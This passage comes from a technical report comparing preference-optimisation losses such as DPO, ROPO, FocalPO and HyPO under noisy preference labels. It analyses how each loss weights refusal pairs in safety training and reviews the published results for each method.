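For DPO, the average weight under noisy labels is 1 − p − ε. Plain DPO on noisy labels therefore behaves, on average, like label-smoothed DPO on clean ones, and stops when p reaches 1 − ε. Adding smoothing on noisy labels lowers the stopping point further, to p = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). Noise correction gives an average weight of 1 − p, the same as DPO on clean labels, which is what Chowdhury and colleagues mean by calling the loss unbiased. The sigmoid loss gives (1 − 2ε) p(1 − p), which is smaller than on clean labels but never changes sign, as expected of a symmetric loss.

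Chowdhury and colleagues tested five of the losses on film reviews. They gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 tokens of a review and trained it to continue in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs, 40% of which they had flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences and later scored the results from 0 to 1. The table lists each loss's score after 1,000 steps and the value of u at which the net push is zero when ε is 0.4. The middle column is this report's own calculation and assumes that they set the smoothing to the true flip rate.

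| Loss | Net push stops at | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected DPO | never | 0.99 |
| Hinge loss | u = 1 | 0.90 |
| DPO | u = 0.41 | 0.88 |
| IPO | u = 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Label-smoothed DPO | u = 0.08 | 0.83 |

The losses that stop later scored higher, except for the near-tie at the bottom. On this account, flipped labels did harm mainly by stalling training close to the reference model, and label smoothing made the stall worse. The averaging argument also suits this set-up because 1,000 steps of 16 pairs make only 1.6 passes through the data, too few for the model to memorise much. Over many passes, a large model could fit each pair's own label, and the net push would no longer describe how the model trains.

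The scores are not strong evidence for noise correction in general. DPO's score was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from step 600 onwards, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. Dividing by 1 − 2ε also makes the noise-corrected weight five times DPO's at the first step, so some of the advantage could come from larger updates, as Shitara and Ochiai found with robust losses for sign language.

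The task may also have been too easy to reveal problems with the weighting. At ε = 0.4 the noise-corrected weight is nearly constant, varying only between 2 and 3. A constant weight gives the simpler loss that Rafailov and colleagues kept as a baseline for film-review sentiment but dropped for summaries and dialogue, where its output was mostly meaningless. A sentiment score near 1 on film reviews therefore does not show that a nearly constant weight would work for longer conversations.

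Noise also increases the number of pairs needed, and no correction removes that increase. In a simplified model, Chowdhury and colleagues show that when a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, noise-corrected DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is about 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

Both corrections need a value for ε. Hugging Face's library lets users set one value between 0 and 0.5 for the whole dataset. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, replaces this single rate with a flip probability that depends on the pair. No value of ε describes a pair in which both responses are refusals, because the label can be correct without indicating whether to refuse.

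### Every pair starts with the same weight

DPO differs from classification in three ways, and the first favours DPO. Every pair starts at u = 0, where the sigmoid loss has its largest weight, 0.25. DPO therefore avoids the tiny starting weights that Ou and Zhang blamed for much of absolute error's underfitting.

This also narrows the difference between the losses, because DPO and the sigmoid loss differ most for pairs with clearly negative u, and no pair starts there. With β = 0.1, a pair reaches u = −3 only if training on other pairs lowers its margin by 30 nats. That might happen to a flipped pair that contradicts many correct ones, or to a correct refusal pair that conflicts with a large amount of data on being helpful. If few pairs fall that far, the two losses should train similar models. The Savage loss, which also gives badly misranked pairs little weight, did about as well as the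 convex losses in Tang and colleagues' summarising experiment. One possible explanation is that few pairs were badly misranked.

Losses without a reference model, such as the popular SimPO, lack this protection. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length in tokens, then multiplies the difference between the preferred and rejected responses by β to get a margin. In the gradients tabulated by Chen and colleagues, a pair's weight, apart from factors of β and the lengths, is σ(γ − margin), where γ is a target that the developer sets. A pair's starting weight therefore depends on the probabilities the model gives the two responses before training.

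Suppose a 20-token refusal has a log-probability of −60 and a 200-token compliant answer has −70. The refusal is more probable as a whole, but per token it stands at −3 nats against −0.35. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the margin is 2 × (−3 + 0.35) = −5.3 and the starting weight is σ(6.3), or 0.998. SimPO copes with this, because its weight is close to 1 for misranked pairs. If a developer replaced its logistic loss with the sigmoid loss to guard against wrong labels, the starting weight would be 0.0018, and the model would barely train on the pair. The tiny starting weights of the 100-class problem would be back, and they would fall on the refusals that the model finds least natural. (SimPO also divides the push on each response by its length, so the two pushes are unequal.)

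### A satisfied pair has moved away from the reference

Because u is measured relative to the reference model, "misranked" and "satisfied" describe how the model has changed from that reference, and either label can be wrong about what the model would now do.

If a refusal's log-probability is 40 nats higher than the compliant answer's under the reference model, and training reduces the gap to 10 nats, then with β = 0.1, u is −3. DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.95, even though the refusal is still about 22,000 times as probable as the compliant answer.

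The reverse case, where the reference again puts the compliant answer 20 nats ahead, is more worrying for safety. IPO reaches its target when the gap has narrowed to 15 nats, with the compliant answer still about three million times as probable as the refusal, and it penalizes any further shift toward the refusal. The hinge loss stops pushing when the compliant answer is still 10 nats ahead. DPO continues past that point, where its weight is 0.27, but the weight falls as the refusal gains more. A smaller β moves all these points toward the refusal, and at β = 0.01 IPO's target would put the refusal 30 nats ahead. But β applies to the whole dataset, so reducing it also weakens the constraint to stay close to the reference on every other pair.

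The subtraction of the reference margin also discards information that robust losses could use. When researchers fine-tune a pretrained classifier, a low p can reveal a wrong label from the first step, because the model already has a fair idea of the answer. Suppose instead that a reference model favours a refusal by 40 nats, and one copy of the pair in the preference data has its label reversed. The reference margin is +40 for the correct copy and −40 for the flipped one, and both start at u = 0 with the same weight. A loss that judges labels by u can tell them apart only after training has moved them in different directions. Everything then depends on the model learning the correct pairs first, as it did for the classifiers trained from scratch. (The raw policy margin would be an unreliable guide too, because it depends so heavily on length.)

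### A pair leaves out every other response

A classifier's labels cover every option, so if the labelled class has a probability of 0.95, all the others share 0.05. A preference pair covers only two of an enormous number of possible responses. With β = 0.1, p = 0.95 means only that the chosen response's log-probability has risen by about 29 nats relative to the rejected one's since training began.

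Azar and colleagues illustrate the freedom this leaves with an example of three possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the data compare only the first two. IPO's loss then fixes only the ratio between those two. If the first always wins and β is 0.5, the best ratio is e, about 2.7 to 1. The probabilities 0.73, 0.27 and 0 give this ratio, and so do 0.073, 0.027 and 0.90. Their proof that IPO has a single best solution requires the data to cover every response the reference model can produce, which no real dataset does.

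Razin and colleagues write DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss as functions of only the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so these losses don't constrain how probable either response is on its own. Cho argues in *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* that nothing in DPO's loss makes a response from the dataset more probable than an arbitrary sequence outside it. To fix this, Cho proposes drawing both responses from the latest version of the model, so that the comparisons keep covering what it is likely to write.

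Of all the solutions that a loss allows, training reaches only one, and the weight does not determine which. The simplest possible model makes this clear. It is a table with one logit for each response, so that a step on a pair raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the rest alone. Imagine two such models facing the same harmful request:

| | Refusal | Compliant answer in the pair | All other responses |
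|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before training | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Model A after training | 73% | 0.2% | 26% |
| Model B before training | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| Model B after training | 4% | 26% | 70% |

In both models, training has raised the refusal's logit by 1 and lowered the compliant answer's by 1. Both policy margins have grown by 2 nats, so u, p and the weight are the same in A and B under any of the six losses. In model A, most of the probability that other responses lost went to the refusal. In model B, the compliant answer lost 24 percentage points and the refusal gained only 3. The rest went to responses outside the pair, some of which may comply with the request in different words.

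The weight determines how strongly a pair changes the model and when it stops changing it. In this table, which responses gain probability depends on how the model had divided it beforehand. In a neural network, it also depends on how a change to one response affects others through shared parameters, which the weight curves don't show.

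## The case for less weight on pairs the model ranks wrongly

DPO pushes hardest on misranked pairs, and Houliston and colleagues warned that this gives wrong labels the strongest updates. The warning has force because flipped labels collect among exactly those pairs. Suppose that a random fifth of the labels are wrong, and that p, as learned from the other pairs, is an accurate estimate of the chance that the chosen response really is better. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a pair's label is wrong:

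ε(1 − p) / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)], with ε = 0.2.

The chance that the label is wrong is about 1% at p = 0.95, 20% at p = 0.5 and 83% at p = 0.05. DPO's weights at the same points are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95, so most of the pairs it weights most heavily would push the model in the wrong direction. A 20% rate of wrong labels is not extreme. *ROPO* cites studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels, whether they came from people or language models.

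The calculation assumes a model that is already more accurate than the labels, but at the first step of DPO p is 0.5 for every pair. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) derive a condition under which lowering the weight of risky data is sure to bring the average gradient closer to its noise-free value. With uniformly random flips, the average of 1 − p over correctly labelled pairs must be below the flip rate. That average is 0.5 at the start of training, so the condition fails for any flip rate under one half, and down-weighting a pair "removes more clean signal than noise". With 20% flips, the condition holds once p averages more than 0.8 on the correctly labelled pairs. The argument for less weight therefore applies mainly later in training.

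### How noise shifts DPO's optimum

Let P* be the probability that people prefer the first of two responses. *ROPO* proves that if random errors flip a share ε of the labels, the expected DPO loss is lowest when the model's comparison probability is

P* + ε(1 − 2P*).

DPO is a cross-entropy loss, so its optimal prediction is the frequency with which the first response wins in the data. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels moves that frequency towards one half by 2ε|P* − ½|, where P* is the frequency without flips. If 60% of people prefer one refusal to another, 20% noise moves the optimum only from 0.60 to 0.56. If everyone prefers a refusal to a compliant answer, it moves from 1 to 0.80, which matches the stopping point of 1 − ε given by the net push. With β = 0.1, the log-odds of the refusal over the compliant answer are then 14 nats above the reference model's, compared with only 4 nats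 at 40% noise.

So random flips do most damage to the clearest preferences, which in safety data are the decisive refusal pairs.

The sigmoid loss, 1 − p, is instead lowest when the model predicts 1 if P* is above one half and 0 if it is below. Randomly flipping labels at any rate under one half doesn't change this best prediction. A developer wants this behavior when every annotator prefers a refusal, but when people split 60 to 40 on a question, the loss trains the model to side entirely with the majority. This is partly why ROPO's developers keep some of the DPO loss.

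### ROPO's weight and its filter

ROPO adds α times the sigmoid loss to the DPO loss. The weights add in the same way, (1 − p) + αp(1 − p), so the pair weight is

(1 − p)(1 + αp)

up to a constant, which the developers choose so that the peak is 1. In their main experiments α is 14. The peak then lies at p = 0.46, just on the misranked side of an undecided pair. A pair at u = −3 gets about 0.4 of the peak weight, and as u becomes more negative the weight levels off at a quarter. ROPO thus plays down a badly misranked pair without ignoring it.

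Correct pairs widen the margin and flipped pairs narrow it, so the benefit under noise can be computed from the point where the two effects balance. For a unanimous preference with 20% of pairs flipped, the margin stops widening at about 38 nats under ROPO's loss, compared with 14 under DPO's. With 40% flipped, it stops at about 20 nats under ROPO's loss, compared with 4 under DPO's.

The other half of the method is a filter. *ROPO* gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, fixes the sum of the weights, and minimises the weighted loss over both the model and the weights. The solution gives a weight of 1 to the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 to the rest. In practice, ROPO alternates between training and discarding the 20% of pairs with the highest loss.

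For this to work, flipped pairs must have higher losses than correct ones before training has finished. The developers prove that this is guaranteed under DPO only when the model is already close to its optimum. With 30% noise and preferences of 60 to 40, every comparison probability must be within 0.04 of its best value, compared with 0.5 under the sigmoid loss. For a given model, the two losses rank the pairs identically because both fall as p rises, so the difference comes from the models they train. DPO's requirement is much looser when preferences are decisive. With the same noise and unanimous preferences, the limit is 0.2, so the theorem is an argument against DPO mostly for pairs where preferences are close.

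When the developers trained Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts, flipped pairs made up 60% of the fifth of pairs with the highest ROPO loss, against about 34% for DPO. So even with ROPO, 40% of the pairs the filter discarded were not flipped and perhaps should have been kept. The trained model then writes new responses to the discarded prompts. ROPO pairs these with the original responses, always treating the new response as the rejected one, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the training data. This step would need checking on refusal data, because one of the original responses may be a compliant answer, and a new pair could rank it above a new refusal.

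### How much ROPO helps

The developers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on two chat datasets and on the Reddit summaries, after randomly reversing 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. GPT-4 compared the chat answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the summaries with the chosen summaries in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won, counting a tie as half a win.

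| Model and data | Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback chat | DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| | ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | DPO | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| | ROPO | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback chat | DPO | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| | ROPO | 68.9 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | DPO | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 |
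| | ROPO | 78.8 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

ROPO also came out ahead on the other chat dataset at every noise level. With 20% of the summary labels flipped, training for three passes instead of one lowered Mistral's win rate from 56.8% to 48.6% under DPO but raised it from 68.8% to 77.8% under ROPO.

These figures combine the effects of the new weight, the filter and the added pairs. In an ablation with Mistral on UltraFeedback at 40% noise, changing the loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering raised it further to 88.1%, and the added pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%. The loss contributed about twice as much as filtering in this comparison, although the developers call filtering the most effective part. With no added flips, the new loss alone scored 89.2%, against 90.6% for DPO.

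Xu and colleagues later tested ROPO as a baseline on label flips that depended on features of the responses instead of pure chance. The results were mixed. On UltraFeedback with 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B won 54.3% of comparisons against its starting model when trained with ROPO and 45.8% when trained with DPO. With 40% flipped, Llama-3.1-8B won 50.3% with ROPO and 56.1% with DPO. The gain from ROPO evidently depends on the kind of error in the labels.

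### FocalPO

FocalPO starts from a different complaint, that DPO seldom corrects the rankings a model gets wrong, so the weight it spends on them is wasted. It adapts focal loss, which researchers in computer vision use to concentrate training on hard examples by multiplying cross entropy by (1 − p)^γ. *FocalPO* reverses the emphasis and multiplies by p^γ:

L = −p^γ log p.

The weight is minus the slope of this loss in u. The product rule gives the slope in p as −p^(γ−1)(1 + γ log p), and the slope of p in u is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two and changing the sign gives

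w(u) = p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p).

When γ = 0, this weight equals DPO's. For any positive γ, both extra factors are below 1, so FocalPO never gives a pair more weight than DPO and favours correctly ranked pairs only by reducing the weight on the others.

At the value the developers used, γ = 0.05, the reduction is mild. By the formula, the weight peaks at about u = −2.25, although the developers describe it as peaking for margins near zero. A pair at u = −3 gets 1.5 times the weight of an undecided pair, compared with 1.9 times under DPO. The Mistral runs used β = 0.01, so the peak lies about 225 nats below the reference margin, further than most pairs are likely to fall.

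The developers scored the models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model compares each model's answers with those of a reference model. The length-controlled column corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct, 8B | DPO | 47.5 | 48.2 | 33.1 |
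| | FocalPO | 49.8 | 54.7 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-Base, 7B | DPO | 18.6 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| | FocalPO | 20.1 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

FocalPO is ahead in all six comparisons, but by more than 2.5 points in only one. That lead, 6.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, is surprisingly large for such a small change to the weight. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, and gaps of one or two points on tests of that size could easily be due to chance.

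The developers also tested the direction of the change by training one model with the factor p^0.05 and another with 1 − p, which emphasises wrongly ranked pairs. The p^0.05 model beat DPO, and the 1 − p model did worse than DPO. The developers conclude that training should concentrate on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

The two factors differ in more than direction, though. The same derivation gives the loss −(1 − p) log p a weight of (1 − p)(1 − p − p log p). At u = −3 this is 1.05, about a tenth more than DPO's 0.95. At u = 3 it is 0.004, less than a tenth of DPO's 0.047. The losing model therefore trained on misranked pairs about as hard as DPO does, but almost stopped training on satisfied ones. Its poor score could just as well be evidence that satisfied pairs need continued training.

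### Other ways to judge a label

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, which weights each pair relative to the rest of its batch. The weight is p^(1/β′)(1 − p), divided by the batch average of p^(1/β′). At the default β′ = 1, this is the sigmoid loss's weight, p(1 − p), divided by the average p. Wu and colleagues derive it from distributionally robust optimisation, which normally means preparing for the worst case, but their formula favours the pairs that already fit the model best. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 61.7% of the time after Dr. DPO and 49.0% after DPO. Without the added flips, Dr. DPO scored only 56.7%. Adding noise should not improve the score,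 so gaps of about five points in this experiment mean little.

Flipping-aware DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, estimates a separate flip probability ε for each pair, using a logistic regression on features such as the lengths of the two responses. Its weight is

(1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

A pair with ε = 0 gets DPO's weight, and a pair with ε = 0.5 gets none. Above 0.5 the weight is negative, so training reverses the label. On UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B trained this way won 68.5% of comparisons with its starting model, against 56.1% when trained with DPO. The test was favourable because a similar regression had chosen which labels to flip, so the errors followed a pattern the method could find. Length would also be a risky clue to wrong labels in refusal data, because a short refusal beside a long compliant answer has an unusual length difference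 whether or not the pair's label is right.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) trains a small network to set the weights. The network takes the sum and the difference of the two implied rewards and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies DPO's weight. Training it requires no clean labels. Qu and colleagues translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjust the network so that the language model ranks the two responses the same way for both versions of the prompt. On Anthropic's dialogues with 30% of labels flipped, GPT-5.1 preferred the resulting model's answer to plain DPO's for 74% of prompts. Using p itself as the multiplier, which again gives the sigmoid loss's weight, achieved 64%. With 40% flipped, the network's average output was almost the same for correct labels (0.52) as for flipped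 ones (0.50). Consistent rankings can also be wrong, since a model that complies with a harmful request will probably comply with the same request in different words.

DPO-PRO relies on the annotators instead of the model. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that each pair comes with a share q of votes for one response, or an estimate of that share. Ordinary DPO with such a label has a net weight of q − p. DPO-PRO first moves q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)) in whichever direction increases the model's loss, where ρ sets the amount of caution. A misranked pair therefore gets more weight than in ordinary DPO, and the margin on a well-ranked pair stops growing sooner. If the vote is unanimous, q does not move, so DPO-PRO would treat a refusal that every annotator prefers just as ordinary DPO does.

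Kim and colleagues report that DPO-PRO beats DPO on reward-model scores at every noise level, but their table shows all three DPO-PRO settings doing worse than DPO when 30% of labels are flipped. At 60% flips, the most cautious setting (ρ = 0.1) won 24.1% of comparisons and DPO won 21.8%. At that noise level every q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the formula for ρ = 0.1 puts each pair's optimum at u = 0. The model trained with that setting therefore had almost nothing to learn, while DPO was learning from labels that were wrong more often than right.

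PORT works on single tokens because a bad response can contain good passages. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by probability, then compares the chosen and rejected tokens at each position. If the rejected token ranks higher, PORT reduces that position's contribution to u. Zhu and colleagues trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data with 30% of the labels flipped, and a safety classifier judged 55% of PORT's answers safe, compared with 42% of DPO's. But with the published settings, PORT's weights run from 1.1 to 2.0, so every position counts for more than in DPO. Part of the gain may come from effectively using a larger β.

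Of these seven methods, only PORT has an evaluation that counts safe answers. The studies of ROPO, FocalPO, Dr. DPO, flipping-aware DPO and the meta-reweighted method measured the quality of chat or summaries, and some also measured agreement with held-out preference labels. Kim and colleagues also measured how well a model designs reward functions for a maternal-health phone service. None of these six studies reports a refusal rate, even where the training data included harmful requests.

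### Satisfied refusal pairs still fade

These methods mostly change the weight where u is negative. A developer who wants a model to keep learning to refuse also needs weight where u is large and positive. The next table shows each method's weight divided by its weight for an undecided pair, using the settings given above.

| Method | u = −3 | u = 3 | u = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.91 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
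| FocalPO | 1.49 | 0.101 | 0.005 |
| ROPO | 0.40 | 0.170 | 0.009 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.18 | 0.181 | 0.010 |

The four methods' weights differ by a factor of ten at u = −3, but all of them fall by a factor of 18 or 19 between u = 3 and u = 6. Each weight is 1 − p times a factor that levels off as p approaches 1, so at large u it shrinks like e^(−u). ROPO and Dr. DPO give satisfied pairs nearly twice DPO's relative weight, but DPO's weight halves with every 0.7 increase in u, so their advantage is equivalent to a difference of about 7 nats when β = 0.1.

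The other methods do no better. The meta-reweighted method and flipping-aware DPO with ε below one half both multiply 1 − p by at most 1. DPO-PRO matches DPO on unanimous pairs and stops earlier on other pairs. PORT enlarges u itself, so its pairs tend to reach the flat end of the curve after fewer nats.

Lowering the weight of misranked pairs leaves satisfied pairs with a larger share of each update. If a batch contains one pair at u = −3 and one at u = 3, the satisfied pair has 5% of the total weight under DPO and 50% under Dr. DPO. This helps if the misranked pair has a flipped label, but if it is a correctly labeled refusal pair that the model has yet to learn, the more important example loses weight.

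None of the four methods in the table solves the problem of satisfied pairs in which the compliant answer is still more probable than the refusal. At u = 3, each method gives such a pair less than a fifth of the weight it gives an undecided pair.

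## The case for continued pressure on refusals

DPO can nearly stop training on a pair while the compliant answer is still more probable than the refusal, and the gradients of robust losses shrink almost as fast on such pairs. Some researchers therefore want to keep training on a refusal until the model is likely to produce it, no matter how far the model has already moved from the reference.

### Rankings that DPO leaves wrong

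Chen and colleagues, who found ranking accuracies below 60%, also measured how often DPO corrects a wrong ranking. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and followed a sample of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop. The training loss had fallen steadily until then, mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. DPO corrected many more rankings only long after the model had begun to overfit.

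The loss formula explains part of this. A refusal draws level with the compliant answer when the policy margin m reaches zero. At that point u = −β m_ref, so the loss on the pair has to fall to

log(1 + exp(β m_ref)).

Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at or below this value. The more the reference favours the compliant answer, the more negative m_ref is and the lower the loss must be. The table gives values from the formula with β = 0.1. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693.

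| Compliant answer's lead under the reference | Loss when the refusal draws level | DPO's weight at that point | Training steps, compared with a constant weight of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 0.50 | – |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.27 | 1.4 times as many |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 0.12 | 2.1 times as many |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 15 times as many |
| 100 nats | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1,100 times as many |

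The last column assumes that each step moves the margin in proportion to the weight and that other pairs don't affect it. Under these assumptions, a deficit of 20 nats slows training but can be overcome, while a deficit of 100 nats is effectively permanent.

The main problem is that training can end far from the minimum of the loss, rather than where that minimum lies. For a pair on which annotators' votes are split, a perfectly trained DPO model would raise the margin by 1/β times the log-odds of the vote. Chen and colleagues used this to calculate what share of pairs such a model would rank correctly on a validation set with recorded votes. For Tulu-2-DPO-7B, the median over a range of β values was 99%, but the real model ranked only 42% correctly.

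Wrong labels do move the optimum, though. With 20% of labels flipped and β = 0.1, DPO stops after a gain of 14 nats, so a refusal that starts 20 nats behind would still be 6 nats behind even with unlimited training.

The 10% figure may not hold for refusals, because all three models trained on one dataset and rankings by total probability depend on length. Chen and colleagues note that chosen responses are usually longer, so they rank lower by total probability than they would by probability per token. Refusals are often shorter than compliant answers, so a reference model may rank more refusal pairs correctly.

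Correct rankings don't guarantee better answers either. In the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and GPT-4's preference for the model's answers rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the answers got worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

### Ignoring the reference when it favours the wrong response

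The problem that Yuan and colleagues call "premature satisfaction" arises on *pessimistic* pairs, where the reference favours the rejected response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reaches the same diagnosis by treating DPO as a smooth version of a margin-ranking loss, in which the reference margin is the target. On these pairs the target is negative, so a model can have a low loss while still favouring the rejected response.

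HyPO, the method of Yuan and colleagues, replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

u = β(m − max(0, m_ref)).

The weight is still 1 − σ(u), and pairs that the reference ranks correctly train exactly as they do under DPO.

In the earlier example of the decisive refusal pair, the refusal starts 20 nats behind and β = 0.1. Once the gap has narrowed to 5 nats, DPO's weight has dropped to 0.18, while HyPO's is 0.62. When the two responses are equally likely, the weights are 0.12 and 0.50. HyPO's weight also falls eventually, reaching 0.12 once the refusal is 20 nats ahead.

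Unlike DPO, HyPO does not start every pair at the same weight. This pair starts at 0.88, compared with 0.50 for a pair on which the reference is neutral. By the step-counting argument behind the last table, the refusal becomes as likely as the rejected response in about a third of the steps it takes under DPO. If the refusal starts 50 nats behind, it takes about a twenty-fifth of the steps.

A related method, SafeDPO, adds an extra margin to the DPO loss only when one response is safe and the other unsafe. *BSO* (2026) calls this margin a heuristic because it was not derived from the objective. If the margin is subtracted from u, setting it to 2 would give the example pair the same weights as HyPO. The margin would also give extra weight to refusals the reference already favoured, and the stopping point would still depend on the reference.

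Yuan and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO by training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with each method, using the same starting checkpoint and settings. The HyPO model ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for the DPO model. GPT-4 chose the HyPO model's answers over the DPO model's in 55.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Against GPT-4's own answers, the HyPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for the DPO model.

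Adding ordinary cross entropy on the chosen response to the DPO loss, with the best of five coefficients, raised the ranking accuracy only to 56.3% and the length-controlled win rate only to 26.1%. On chat data, then, making the chosen response more likely in general helped less than keeping up the pressure on wrongly ranked pairs.

The comparison used β = 0.01, which makes the result harder to interpret. At that value, a reference margin of −20 raises a pair's starting weight only from 0.50 to 0.55, and a margin of −200 would be needed to reproduce the weights in the example. Such margins are plausible because chat answers run to hundreds of tokens, but many will arise more because the chosen response is longer than because the model judges poorly. HyPO may therefore put some of its extra pressure on length. The raw win rate rose by 6.6 points, and the length-controlled win rate rose by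 4.5.

HyPO's larger published gains, which average 41.2% relative to DPO's scores, come from a version that adds a fixed extra margin and uses a reference model that had already been through preference training. In an ablation on the Llama models, removing both additions eliminated 4.2 of the 8.9 points that HyPO had gained. Yuan and colleagues report no refusal rates. They conclude that HyPO maintains or improves performance on other tasks, but its score on grade-school mathematics was lower than DPO's in three of four settings, including 49.7% against 54.7% for the Llama-3 base model.

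Better reference models would not remove the pessimistic pairs. On UltraFeedback, about 45% of pairs were pessimistic even under a reference trained with SimPO. That share comes from chat data and could be quite different for refusals.

Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that HyPO may amplify wrong labels, because a good reference will disagree with them. The size of the problem can be roughly estimated from the net push in the averaging argument. The table shows where training would balance, at β = 0.1, if random errors reversed some copies of a decisive refusal pair. Positive numbers mean the refusal is ahead.

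| Refusal's lead under the reference | Labels flipped | Final lead under DPO | Final lead under HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 nats | 20% | −6 | +12 |
| −20 nats | 40% | −16 | −3 |
| +20 nats | 20% | +34 | +32 |
| +20 nats | 40% | +24 | +17 |

With 20% of labels flipped, HyPO corrects the ranking that DPO leaves wrong and loses almost nothing on the refusal that was already ahead. At 40%, it pushes that refusal below where it began. The tradeoff looks good for moderate random noise, but this doesn't extend to systematic errors, where the labels may be wrong in the same direction on most copies of a request.

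### Decisive pairs in a mixed batch

A pair also competes with the rest of its batch. Suppose that 30% of the pairs in a batch are decisive refusal pairs at u = 3 and the other 70% are both-refusal pairs at u = 0.5. DPO gives each decisive pair a weight of 0.047 and each both-refusal pair 0.378. The decisive pairs' share of the total weight is therefore

(0.3 × 0.047) / (0.3 × 0.047 + 0.7 × 0.378),

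or about 5%. At the first step of training, when every pair had the same weight, it was 30%. With the sigmoid loss, the weights are 0.045 and 0.235 and the share is about 8%. Most of the remaining weight goes to teaching the model which of two refusals a reward model liked better.

The values of u here are invented for illustration. The share of weight is also only a rough guide to the share of the update, because pairs with equal weights can have gradients of different lengths.

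Whether a 5% share is too little for the decisive pairs depends on how far ahead the reference put the refusals. At β = 0.1, the refusals in these pairs have gained 30 nats. If the reference had put them 20 nats ahead, they now lead by 50, and a low weight seems reasonable. If it had put them 20 nats behind, they lead by only 10. HyPO would then give each decisive pair a weight of 0.27 and raise their share to 23%, provided the reference was neutral between the two refusals in the other pairs. If the reference often ranked those other pairs wrongly, HyPO would raise their weights too.

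The mixture is realistic, since Razin and colleagues found two refusals for over 70% of their prompts. Other safety datasets contain few decisive pairs for other reasons. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's dialogues, and kept only the 11.8% with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. In Anthropic's data, 87% of the rejected responses were safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the *chosen* responses were unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two responses without requiring that it be safe. Continued pressure on those pairs would train a model to give milder unsafe responses, so a developer needs to filter the data before increasing the weight on any pairs.

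Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* that ambiguous pairs can dominate a batch's gradient when the reference model is poorly aligned with human preferences. Their method, RAPPO, splits each batch into pairs the reference ranks correctly and pairs it doesn't, then discards the few in the second group with the highest loss. HyPO would instead increase the weight on largely the same pairs.

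On a toxicity task, Zhu and colleagues report toxic output rates of 6.30% for DPO and between 2.28% and 2.64% for three versions of RAPPO. Discarding up to four pairs from each batch of 32 improved the reward score, but discarding eight made it worse than discarding one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, RAPPO's helpfulness score was 34.8% higher than DPO's. Its harmlessness score was 21% lower, which Zhu and colleagues count as a gain, so the scale presumably measures harm. Many of that dataset's chosen responses are unsafe, so discarding pairs that the reference model ranks opposite to their labels could help simply by removing bad labels.

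RAPPO would do little for the illustrative batch. It would keep the decisive pairs because their loss is low, and discarding four both-refusal pairs from the batch of 32 would raise the decisive pairs' share only from 5% to about 6%. The method has a larger effect when the compliant answer in a decisive pair was already more likely than the refusal under the reference model and training has widened the gap. That pair has one of the highest losses in the batch, so RAPPO would drop it.

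### Training the refusal and the harmful answer separately

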